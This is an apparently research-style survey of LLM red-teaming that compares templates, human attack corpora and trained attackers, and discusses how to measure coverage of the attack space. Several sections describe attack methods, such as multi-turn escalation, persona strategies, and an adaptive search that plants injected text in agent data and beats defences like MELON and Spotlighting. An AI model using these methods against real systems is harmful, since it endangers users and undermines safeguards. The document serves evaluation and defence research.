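# Templates, human attack data and trained attackers in LLM red-teaming: how much of the attack space each covers

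## What do red-teamers search, and how large is it?

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail. Here, the system is either a large language model (LLM), which writes text in reply to text, or an agent, a program that uses an LLM to browse the web, read files and run code for its user. Developers train these models to refuse some requests and to prioritise some people's instructions over others'. Red-teamers look for inputs on which that training fails. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines red-teaming as a structured search for flaws, including behaviour that nobody foresaw, so it involves more than checking a list of known failures.

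The target is the model or system under attack. The goal is the specific forbidden outcome the attacker wants, such as instructions for making a weapon, or a user's private files sent to a stranger. In a jailbreak, the user gets the target to break its own safety rules. In a prompt injection, text that the target reads overrides what its user or developer asked for. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, splits prompt injection into a direct form, where the user types the overriding text, and an indirect form, where an attacker plants it in a web page, document or tool output that an agent later reads. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the agent's user. A jailbreaker only has to send messages and read replies, while an indirect injection requires control over something the target will read.

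A turn is one message from the attacker plus the target's reply, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of turns in one attack. Some attacks need only one turn. Others start with harmless questions and make the request more explicit later. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MT-JailBench* that by then the model may already have accepted part of the attacker's framing.

A judge decides whether an attack worked. The judge can be a person, a simple program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function $J$ that takes a request and a response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. They distinguish it from $s$, the verdict that an ideal expert would return. Testers want to know $s$ but can compute only $J$, which is often a poor stand-in. A yes-or-no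 verdict also hides differences in harm, and Anthropic has drafted a framework for grading jailbreaks by severity.

Red-teamers usually summarize results with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of either goals or attempts on which an attack succeeds. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds exactly once on 50 of them, the ASR is 5% by attempt and 50% by goal. Wallace and colleagues count by goal, so one working attack per goal is enough. An ASR counted this way tends to rise with the attacker's query budget (the number of messages it may send to the target). When Zhang and colleagues reran five published multi-turn attacks under equal budgets, some of the attacks lost much of their advantage.

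### An attack as a sequence of decisions

Researchers who train attackers borrow a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A Markov decision process describes an agent that repeatedly observes a state and picks an action; the state and the action together fix the odds of what comes next. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Automatic LLM Red Teaming*, put multi-turn red-teaming into this form, and so, in slightly different notation, did Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, the paper that introduced a training method called DialTree. In the DialTree version, the state after turn $t$ is

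$$s_t = \{g, [(c_1, q_1, r_1), \ldots, (c_t, q_t, r_t)]\}$$

where $g$ is the goal, $q_i$ is the attacker's message at turn $i$, $r_i$ is the target's reply, and $c_i$ is the reasoning the attacker wrote out privately before sending the message. An attack then runs as follows:

- At the start the state holds only the goal, because nobody has said anything yet.
- The attacker acts by writing some private reasoning and a message.
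- The target replies, and adding the reply to the record gives the new state. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same message can lead to different states on different tries.
- The judge scores the result, and its score is the reward.
- The cycle repeats until the judge declares success or the conversation hits a turn limit, which is five in the DialTree experiments.

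The attacker sees the entire state, while the target sees the dialogue but not the goal or the attacker's reasoning, so an innocent-looking first question gives it nothing to refuse. Testers also decide how much of the dialogue the target sees. Belaire and colleagues complain that common set-ups withhold earlier turns from the target, which makes the attacker look more effective because the target cannot see the pattern across turns.

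Papers that share this formulation still reward different things. Guo and colleagues give a reward of 1 if any reply in the conversation scores above 0.5 on an automatic harm classifier, and 0 otherwise. Belaire and colleagues subtract the harm score of the attacker's own message from that of the target's reply, so an attacker gets a higher reward for drawing out something harmful with an innocuous message. In *MJ* (2026), another multi-turn jailbreaking paper, the reward is a judge's score between −1 and 1. All of these rewards are versions of $J$, not $s$, so an attacker that learns to trigger the classifier with harmless text still counts as successful. Guo and colleagues list this among the difficulties of their problem, because a mathematical answer can be checked, whereas a jailbreak can only be scored by an imperfect proxy.

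Treating the attack as a sequence also explains why an attacker might send a message that gains nothing at once. *Value Probes* (2026) writes the value of a position in the conversation, for an attacker that chooses its messages by some rule $\pi$, as

$$V^{\pi}(s) = r(s) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}(s')]$$

Here $r(s)$ is the judge's score now, $s'$ is the position after one more turn, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the messages the attacker might send and the replies the target might give, and $\gamma$ discounts later turns. A friendly opening question can have $r(s) = 0$ and still have a high value if it tends to lead to higher scores later. On this view, a red-team audit is a search through a tree of conversations, where each branch is a different next message.

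The tree describes indirect prompt injection less well. OpenAI's attacker model, GPT-Red, can test a draft on the target, revise it based on the result and test it again. The training procedure then discards these practice runs and plants only the final text, typically in a single tool response or file. A large query budget therefore does not imply a long conversation, because many queries may go into producing one piece of text.

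### Counting the conversations

The attack space is the set of all trajectories an attacker could produce under stated rules of access, so it changes when the rules change. Zhang and colleagues let their attackers send and read text, but not see the model's weights, its word probabilities or the developer's hidden instructions. GPT-Red often gets word probabilities from its practice runs, but it is allowed to alter only one tool response or a few unprivileged files.

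The number of possible attack plans grows quickly with the number of turns. A strategy here is a general approach, such as adopting a persona or asking a follow-up question, rather than the specific wording. If an attacker can choose from ten strategies at every turn, there are 10 one-turn plans and 100 two-turn plans. With $k$ strategies and $T$ turns there are $k^T$ plans, so five turns give $10^5$, or 100,000. Researchers use similar figures. Belaire and colleagues give their attacker ten guide prompts to choose from at each turn, eight built on personas and two generic, and DialTree limits attacks to five turns. The 100,000 plans are for a single goal, so the 200 goals that Guo and colleagues evaluate on would make 20 million.

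That count does not include differences in wording. If each strategy had only 100 usable phrasings, the attacker would have 1,000 possible messages per turn and $10^{15}$ five-turn sequences. Counting every possible string gives numbers with no practical meaning, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows $10^{500}$ messages of 100 pieces each, nearly all of them gibberish. It therefore makes more sense to count strategies than strings, even though people can argue about where one strategy ends and the next begins.

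The target's replies enlarge the space further. Sorting them crudely into refusals, partial answers and full answers gives each turn 30 possible outcomes instead of 10, which makes 24.3 million five-turn trajectories if the attacker always continues to the fifth turn. An adaptive attacker, one that changes course in response to the target, has even more plans to choose from. A complete adaptive plan needs a strategy for every possible history of replies: one decision at the first turn, then 3, 9, 27 and 81 at the later ones, or 121 in all. With ten options for each decision, there are $10^{121}$ such plans. That is too many to list, so every red-teaming method can test only a tiny sample of them.

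The count overstates the number of distinct attacks, because many of the 100,000 plans would make no sense as conversations and many others would be near-duplicates (a persona who is a teacher, then the same persona as a parent). If thousands of plans exploit one underlying weakness, a tester who tries a handful of them may well find it. A large unexplored region could contain new failures or old ones reworded, and finding out which requires some measure of coverage, the share of the space that testing has reached. ASR does not measure coverage, because an attacker that beats every goal with the same five-turn plan scores 100% after trying only one of the 100,000 plans.

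### Where the attacks come from

Attacks come from four sources. The simplest is the template, a fixed text or script into which the tester inserts a goal. Templates are easy to run in bulk, and automated scanners rely on stored probes like these. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) introduces developers to one such scanner, an open-source tool from NVIDIA.

The second source is the attack corpus, a collection of attacks that people have written or selected and that anyone can replay against a new model. Anthropic has released red-teaming data, and its *Red teaming and model evaluations* reports that one dataset was downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar, runs a replay test that sends a model prompts curated from an early red-teaming study, has a judge label each response safe or unsafe, and reports the fraction that are safe,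 which is one minus the attack success rate (ASR).

Live experts change their approach as they attack the target. Some compete for money, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for people who find ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. Others work for governments. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI, the US and UK government AI testing bodies, access to several versions of the classifiers that guard its models, and the bodies' red-teamers found vulnerabilities before and after deployment.

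The last source is the automated attacker, most often a language model that writes the messages while a second model or a classifier judges the replies. NIST notes that this arrangement needs no human to refine a candidate jailbreak. A prompted attacker is a model that someone has told to attack, with no change to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can still adapt within a conversation because it reads the target's replies. Training adjusts a trained attacker's weights to make rewarded attacks more likely, and the attacker carries what it learned into the next conversation. It learns an attack policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next message in each state. Wallace and colleagues used both kinds, first a frozen prompted model to test their attack tools and then GPT-Red, which they trained against defender models that were learning at the same time.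 *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, describes many of the strongest recent attackers as products of reinforcement learning.

Attacks also differ in whether they use the target's replies. In a frozen attack, every message is written before the target has replied to anything. A five-message script sends the same messages whether the target refuses at the second turn or offers more than the attacker asked for, so it follows only one of the 100,000 plans. In a live search, the attacker uses the replies to choose the next message. Templates and corpora are normally frozen and human experts normally search live, but automated attackers may do either. Of the five multi-turn methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, three draft the whole sequence of prompts before the conversation begins, though they can revise a message that fails.

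The categories overlap in practice. Saving a trained attacker's successful dialogues creates a new corpus, and GPT-Red can write code that fills in templates. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, classifies methods that fit more than one of its categories by their dominant mechanism, which is probably the best anyone can do.

### The claim under test

The two 2025 papers that cast red-teaming as a decision process also make a claim about how much of the attack space other methods cover. Guo and colleagues write that existing approaches rely either on manual work by experts or on automated methods with predefined templates and human-curated attack data, and that most of these use single-turn attacks. They say such methods "did not explore the vast space of possible multi-turn attacks". They present DialTree as a method that explores this space systematically and discovers new strategies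 without manually curated data.

In August 2025, Belaire and colleagues made a narrower criticism, faulting automated methods that depend on brittle templates or stop after one turn, but not manual testing. They say automated testing has failed to reproduce the behaviour of real attackers, who probe over several exchanges and adapt. They report that their trained agent uncovers subtle vulnerabilities that existing methods miss.

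The combined claim is that templates, curated data and manual testing leave most multi-turn trajectories unexplored, and that learned policies explore them. How much the older sources cover depends on what testers have tried and on how finely the space is divided. The claim about learned policies needs separate evidence of which attacks a trained attacker tries. A high success rate doesn't show this, because the rewards in both papers are given for harmful replies and include no term for trying something new.

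## How can one tell how much of the attack space has been covered?

Suppose two attackers try the same 100 goals against the same target. Attacker A succeeds on 90, always with the same strategy, while attacker B succeeds on 60, using eight strategies. A has the higher attack success rate (ASR), but ASR doesn't measure how many different strategies an attacker found.

Now the developer patches A's strategy so that it no longer works on any goal. If B never used that strategy, it keeps all 60 of its successes. If the strategy was one of B's eight and each accounted for an equal share, B loses 60/8 = 7.5 successes on average and keeps about 52. In the worst case, the patched strategy accounted for 53 successes and the other seven for one each, so B keeps 7. These figures assume that only one strategy works on each goal. Where a second one also works, B keeps more. A developer who retests only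 with A will see an ASR of 0%, even though at least seven strategies still work.

Even the number of strategies is not enough, because "eight strategies" describes both the even split and the lopsided one. Normalized Shannon entropy separates them. If $p_i$ is the share of successes that strategy $i$ won, and there are $k$ strategies, it is

$$J = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln k}$$

which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when one strategy wins nearly everything. B scores 1 in the even case and 0.28 in the lopsided one.

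*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split between ASR and variety in a real system, an automated attacker for indirect prompt injection built mostly at Google. The system's Explore expert proposes tests in places not yet confirmed as vulnerable, and its Exploit expert repeats and extends what has already worked. A unique vulnerability is a combination of harmful consequence, injection method and location of the injected text that has succeeded at least once. With only the Exploit expert running, the ASR was 45.5% and the system found 24 unique vulnerabilities. With only the Explore expert, the ASR dropped to 40.0% but the count rose to 81. With both, the ASR was 52.4% and the count was 96.

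The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. In tests of ASPIRE against three defences, PI-Guard cut the ASR from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON cut it only to 51.0%. *AutoPI* points out that MELON nevertheless removed 18.8% of the unique vulnerabilities and PI-Guard only 12.5%.

He and colleagues report that their attacks reached 98.4% of the agents' tools and every environment where an attacker could plant text. But nobody knows how many exploitable combinations of consequence, method and location exist, so the 96 found could be most of them or a small fraction.

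### Filling in a grid

Researchers usually measure coverage by drawing a grid, with kinds of harm along one side and attack strategies along the other, and counting the share of cells in which some attack has succeeded. Rainbow Teaming (2024) is an early example. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) classes it as quality-diversity search, which keeps the best solution found so far in each cell instead of a single best solution overall. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, criticized automated methods for focusing on attack success rate and neglecting coverage. Their system, HARM, works top-down, generating test cases from a detailed taxonomy of risks and probing the target over several turns.

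*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) plots how such a grid fills up. Its targets are agents like OpenClaw, which keep memory, settings and skill files between sessions. The grid crosses 9 risk categories with 12 attack strategies, giving 108 cells. The paper fills it once for "inject" attacks, which try to get malicious text into the agent's saved files, and once for "trigger" attacks, which start with the text already there and test whether the agent acts on it. It reports that the first 500 successful attacks filled more than 95 cells (about 88%) for trigger attacks and more than 65 (about 60%) for inject attacks.

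Those percentages need some care because the text counts successful attacks, while the plot's axis counts all generated samples. At the success rates after 1,500 samples (46.1% for trigger and 20.1% for inject), 500 generated samples of each type would contain only about 230 and 100 successes, respectively.

Coverage also looks higher when the grid leaves out some of the ways attacks differ. Li and colleagues sort their attacks by risk, strategy, stage and which of five saved files carries the malicious text. Using all four gives a grid of 9 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 1,080 cells. The benchmark they built from the results covers 100 of the 108 pairings of risk and strategy (93%), but only 300 of its 330 cases involve the saved files, so it can fill at most 28% of the larger grid.

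Coarse grids fill up quickly. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores coverage over six threat categories, so one success in each is enough for 100%. A grid that gives each attack one strategy label also loses the order of strategies in a conversation, since it puts all of the nearly 250,000 five-turn sequences of 12 strategies into 12 columns. This is probably the most serious gap for multi-turn attacks, because the grid can be full after only one sequence per column has been tried.

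An empty cell is also ambiguous, because nobody may have tried that combination, the attacker may have tried it badly, or the target may have resisted a competent attempt. Even a thorough attacker will leave most cells empty if the target is robust. He and colleagues therefore keep a map that separates confirmed vulnerabilities from partial, failed and untested ones, and they do not treat a failed attempt as proof of security.

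A last difficulty is circularity, because Li and colleagues use the same grid to guide their attack generator and to grade it. They regularly show the generator which combinations have few samples and instruct it to prioritize those. This is reasonable, because an unguided generator tends to concentrate on a few familiar pairings. But the four validation checks they describe establish only that an attack can reach the agent and that a program can judge the outcome, not that the attack uses the strategy on its label.

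### Measuring how far apart the attacks are

Some researchers skip the categories and measure how much attacks differ from each other. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes the two common versions. SelfBLEU measures how many short runs of words an attack shares with earlier ones, so a low score means fresh wording. The other version uses an embedding model, which converts each text $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ so that texts with similar meanings usually point in similar directions. The distance between two attacks is then

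$$d(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\| \, \|\phi(x')\|}$$

which is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones.

Neither version measures strategy directly. An attacker can get a good SelfBLEU score by rewriting one persona trick fifty times. It can get a large embedding distance by applying the same trick to tax fraud and then to lock-picking, because the topics differ. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* notes that pursuing diversity in embeddings does not necessarily produce diversity in attack style or risk category. Surface edits can also inflate the distances.

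Averaging the distances also loses information. If 80 attacks form two tight clusters of 40 that point in opposite directions, the average distance between pairs is about 1.01. If they form eight tight clusters of ten, all at right angles to each other, the average is about 0.89, so an attacker with two strategies scores as more diverse than one with eight. Real embeddings are rarely this tidy, but the example shows why a single average can't replace a count of strategies. Distance also doesn't measure the fraction of the attack space covered, since a set of attacks can be widely spread and still miss most of that space.

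Distance is more useful for deciding whether a particular attack is new. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* includes a novelty score that measures an attack's distance from known starting examples and from patterns in public benchmarks.

### Comparing with attacks that somebody else found

One can also measure coverage by hiding a set of known attacks from an automated attacker and counting how many it rediscovers. If experts found 200 attacks and the attacker finds matches for 150, it has covered 75% of that set. The advantage is that the reference set comes from outside the attacker's own search.

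*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) compares automatically generated test cases with the human-curated prompts in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. Its own test cases are closer to the human prompts than those generated by PAIR, an earlier automated attacker, but the comparison does not measure how many human prompts have no generated counterpart.

A rediscovery score depends heavily on what counts as a match. Matching by topic will give a much higher share than matching by strategy and turn order. The held-back set also leaves out attacks the experts missed, and an attacker gets no credit for finding them. If the set is public, the attacker model may have read it during training, which would contaminate the score.

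### Trading one measure against another

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, reports several measures side by side, so readers can see how improving one worsens others. It starts from 14 written safety policies, each describing a whole category of harm, and scores an attacker on three measures besides ASR.

- Coverage is the share of policies on which more than 10% of the attacker's prompts succeed. Near-duplicate prompts do not count.
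- Diversity is the average number of distinct topics per policy in a sample of up to 1,000 successful prompts. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm sort the prompts into topics.
- Fidelity compares the attacks with real users' prompts by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. A score of 0.5 means, roughly, that the attacks are twice as surprising as the real prompts.

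The attacker was Google's Gemma 3, and the target was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker wrote 20,000 prompts for each policy. A prompt counted as a success only if the judge marked all five of the target's sampled replies as unsafe.

| Attacker in *Jailbreak-Zero* | Policies covered (of 14) | Average ASR | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Prompted, told to avoid the topics of earlier successes | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
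| Prompted, steered towards users' wording | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained on successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on successes, similar examples removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Same, plus training for realistic wording | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training only on successful attacks more than doubled the ASR and added four policies, but the number of topics fell from 196 to 182. So an attacker can improve on both ASR and risk coverage while covering each risk more narrowly. Removing similar examples from the training data nearly doubled the number of topics but lowered the ASR by 3.7 points and the number of policies by one. The last attacker in the table beats the plain prompted one on every measure, so improving one measure doesn't always mean lowering another, but no attacker is best on all of them.

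These measures also have limits. A policy on which 1,900 of 20,000 prompts succeed counts as uncovered because 9.5% is below the threshold, whereas a single success fills a cell in the AutoRedClaw grid. The two papers' coverage figures therefore can't be compared. Diversity counts topics, so an attacker with one strategy and 300 subjects would score as very diverse. Fidelity scores are higher for attacks that resemble ordinary users' prompts. This makes them more suitable for estimating everyday risk than the risk from a determined attacker, who has no reason to write like an ordinary user. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that high coverage can mean either a better attacker or a weaker target.

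### Estimating the classes nobody has seen

All of these measures describe attacks that people have already found or categories they have already written down. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistics to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input corresponds to a caught insect, and the input's species is, for example, the path it takes through the program's code.

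Applied to red-teaming, each successful attack would be one insect and its strategy, or some finer class, would be the species. Let $n$ be the number of successful attacks, $f_1$ the number of classes that turned up exactly once, and $f_2$ the number that turned up exactly twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success belongs to a new class is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 20 of 1,000 successful attacks belong to classes seen only once, the estimated chance that the next successful attack belongs to a new class is 20/1,000, or 2%. This is a sensible guess because an attack picked at random from the 1,000 has exactly a 2% chance of belonging to a class that doesn't appear among the other 999.

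A second formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many classes remain unseen:

$$\hat{f}_0 = \frac{n-1}{n} \cdot \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

For large $n$ the first factor is almost 1. If 10 classes turned up twice, the result is $20^2/(2 \times 10)$ = 20 unseen classes. This is a lower bound, so the matching estimate of coverage is an upper bound, as *The Rest is Silence* (2025) notes when applying the method to musical vocabularies. If the 1,000 successes fell into 80 classes, the estimated total is 100, and the attacker has found at most about 80% of the classes.

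That 80% is compatible with the 2%. The next success has a 98% chance of belonging to a known class because the unseen classes are rare for this attacker, not because there are few of them. The 98% is the more relevant figure if real attackers are expected to behave like the test attacker, and the 80% is more relevant if the concern is an adversary who specializes in the rare classes.

Böhme tried the method on a fuzzer called AFL, testing a widely used image library. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had been exercised by only one input and 70 by two. The formulas gave a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would find a new path, and an estimated coverage of 77.6%. Estimated coverage rose to about 98% after 24 hours, and after a week AFL had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths. The raw path count alone would have given a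 tester no principled way to decide when to stop.

### Where the estimates break

Böhme states that the estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer in use can generate. This is a severe restriction for red-teaming, because an attacker can appear to have covered everything simply by being narrow. Attacker A from the start of this section wins every time with one strategy. If strategies are the classes, A's sample contains no singletons, so the estimated chance of finding a new class is zero. Replaying a single template would give the same estimate.

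Böhme describes a related problem in software testing. Some programs read a file only if it begins with the right code, so a fuzzer can't discover anything behind that check until it happens to produce the code. Conversations could plausibly work the same way, with a whole group of attacks becoming possible only after the target has accepted a certain premise at an earlier turn. If an attacker never gets the target to accept that premise, its results will contain no sign of those attacks, not even singletons.

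The formulas also assume that the chance of drawing each class stays fixed. AFL violates this assumption because it saves inputs that discover something and builds new ones from them. Nearly six hours into Böhme's test, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000, then suddenly jumped. The coverage estimate dropped steeply and took about 12 hours to recover. The formula can also overestimate the total number of paths, although it is supposed to give a minimum. The 12-hour figures give a total of about 6,370, well above the 5,408 that Böhme estimated after a week.

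Böhme argued that this bias fades as a fuzzer runs out of discoveries, and that the estimates performed well on AFL overall. Later papers describe a more persistent problem. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls it the key challenge, since the probability of finding a given error rises during the run, and proposes new estimators to handle it. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) still describes adaptive bias as preventing accurate estimates.

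Attackers that learn could distort coverage estimates in either direction. A trained attacker that settles on a few rewarded strategies will produce fewer singletons over time, so its estimated coverage rises as its actual range shrinks. A generator that steers away from filled cells, like Li and colleagues', will tend to leave many classes with one example each, which makes the unseen part look larger than it is. Freezing the attacker's weights and memory before drawing the sample partly corrects this. The attacker can still react to the target within a conversation, because the whole trajectory counts as one draw. The estimate then applies only to that frozen attacker.

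The estimates also depend on how the classes are defined. If every rewording is its own class, all 1,000 successes are singletons and the estimated chance of a new class is 100%, but sorting the same attacks into six broad categories would probably reduce it to zero. Judge errors also matter more than usual, because the estimates rest on the rarest results. If 10 of the 20 singletons were harmless replies that the judge misread as successes, removing them would cut the Good-Turing estimate to about 1% and Chao's bound from 20 unseen classes to 5.

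Nobody appears to have used Good-Turing, Chao's bound or STADS to measure the coverage of red-teaming on language models. Researchers have used the same statistics on these models for other purposes. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much a model knows beyond what it has shown, and warns that the plain Good-Turing estimator has extremely high variance. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a question could take. Red-teamers could use the same approach fairly easily if they agreed on a set of classes and kept the attacker frozen.

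Red-teamers can already extrapolate from a small sample how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 test prompts to predict the highest success probability among 10,000 to 90,000 later ones, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This helps developers estimate the worst-case risk at scale, but the method assumes that the later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and it doesn't estimate how many kinds of attack remain undiscovered.

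When testing finds no failures, the number of tests limits what anyone can conclude. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives a threshold harm rate. Above it, a clean result on a modest benchmark is strong evidence of safety, but below it, no fixed benchmark of feasible size can provide the specified level of evidence. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 causes a failure, a test of 10,000 independent prompts will find no failures only about once in 22,000 tries. If the rate is one in a million, the same test will find no failures 99% of the time, so the tester learns almost nothing from a clean result. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

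## What do templates and saved human attacks reach?

A template suite combines every wrapper (the fixed part of a template, such as a role-play scene or an encoding) with every goal. Six wrappers and 7,826 goals make 46,956 attacks. A seventh wrapper would add 7,826 attacks but only one strategy.

The scanner garak works largely this way. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (*garak*, 2024) modelled it on Nmap, a program that finds the computers and services on a network by sending packets and analysing the responses. Garak's "probes" send prompts to the target, and its "detectors" each check the replies for a particular failure. Optional "buffs" alter the prompts first, for example by translating or paraphrasing them. The current version has more than 190 probes and by default collects five replies to each prompt, because a model's answers vary.

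Some of garak's newer probes let the user choose the wrapper and the goal separately. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, which describes the feature as experimental as of July 2026, calls these the technique and the intent. The user picks a technique and a category of goals, and garak expands the category into individual goals. The results go into a matrix of techniques against goals, much like the grids in the previous section. A template suite can always try every pair in such a grid, but the number of successes depends on the target. garak's design also calls for checking how the target responds without a wrapper, since a wrapper makes no difference if the target would have complied anyway.

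According to garak's *Writing a Probe*, a standard probe builds its full list of prompts and applies any buffs before sending any of them, so no reply can affect a later prompt. The guide asks for about 30 prompts per probe and for published or experimental evidence that the attack has worked somewhere. The evidence requirement keeps out weak probes, but it also means an attack normally enters the suite only after somebody has found it by other means.

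garak does have probes that react to the target. garak's Foot In The Door probe uses an attacker model to escalate from safe requests to harmful ones, and garak's GOAT probe has an attacker model study each reply before it writes the next message. Default scans leave both out, so a developer who never changes the settings will not run either.

A fixed template can also cover several turns. *Automating Deception* uses templates to produce 1,500 multi-turn scenarios based on the foot-in-the-door principle, in which a small request makes a larger one easier to accept. Since the scenarios share that principle, they probably contain far fewer than 1,500 strategies. The documentation of Strands Agents, a toolkit that includes red-teaming, distinguishes attacks that send a scripted sequence from those in which an attacker model changes its approach each turn.

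Of the $10^{121}$ plans counted earlier, only $10^5$ ignore the target's replies, and a library of scripts can contain only those. This comparison makes scripts look worse than they are, because any sequence of strategies that an adaptive attacker ends up using is also one of the $10^5$ scripts. But an adaptive attacker can use the replies to look for a sequence that works on this target, without trying all $10^5$.

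### Where saved attacks come from

Attack corpora come from hired experts, contests and ordinary conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines six public datasets that total 2,224,629 conversations. Two come from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON and contain 6,399 and 72,050 conversations. The two largest, LMSYS and WildChat, each record about a million ordinary conversations.

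Researchers have to separate the attacks from the other saved conversations. Creo and colleagues read samples from the DEF CON data and from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats, and found that most of the conversations were not jailbreak attempts. Their automatic filter labelled only 36,288 of the 2.2 million conversations (1.6%) as successful jailbreaks. A contest's rules also affect which attacks it collects. For example, a contest that rewards the shortest working prompt will collect mostly short prompts.

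When testers replay a saved conversation on another model, the attacker's messages may respond to things that only the original target wrote. A one-message attack avoids this problem, but its author still had a particular model in mind. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by IBM researchers, warns that attacks in public datasets are often tailored to specific models and can create a false sense of security when testers use them on others.

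### Static tests against adaptive ones

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the paper's own attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent everyday tasks and plants hostile instructions in the data it reads. The static attack was a single template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack was a search:

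- A language model writes eight candidate texts.
- The system plants each one in the agent's data and records what the agent does.
- A second model scores the results from 1 to 10.
- A database keeps the promising candidates, and the first model sees a selection of them, with their scores and the agent's responses, before it writes the next eight.

The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Under the static attack, the attack success rate (ASR) was as low as 1%, but the search raised it above 95% for both defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported ASR of 2%, which the search raised to 96%.

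The detailed results vary more than these headline figures. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

| Target in *The Attacker Moves Second* | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
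| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PI-Guard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Static attacks had a 0% success rate against four of the eight targets, but the search broke those four in between 47% and 89% of scenarios. One of them is GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, so static attacks can also miss weaknesses in an undefended model. GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting is also an exception to the claim that search succeeds more than 95% of the time.

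One reason for the gap is that developers fit their defences to known attacks. The last two rows illustrate this. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers fine-tuned against template injections. The training cut the static ASR from 35% to 5%, but the search ASR only from 100% to 96%. The median number of queries the attacker needed also rose, from 14 to 37. Another defence, RPO, adds a protective prompt that its developers had optimized against earlier attacks and the output of automated attackers. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning still beat it 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues argue that real attacks will inevitably differ from the examples a defence was built on.

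The other reason is that a fixed attack can't adapt to a defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. A template written before MELON existed could get past this check only by luck. The search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without information about MELON. When Nasr and colleagues gave it the details of the defence, it soon found injections that behave differently in the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

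However, the comparison overstates how much of the gap comes from reacting to feedback, because the template gets one text per scenario while the search gets hundreds. A fairer control would use 800 different fixed texts, but the paper doesn't include one. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, the median success took 13 queries. Each round has eight queries, so half of the successes came after at most one round of feedback. Many of them may be due more to new wording and repeated tries than to adaptation. The results also don't measure how much of the attack space the template missed, since all the successful texts could share a strategy.

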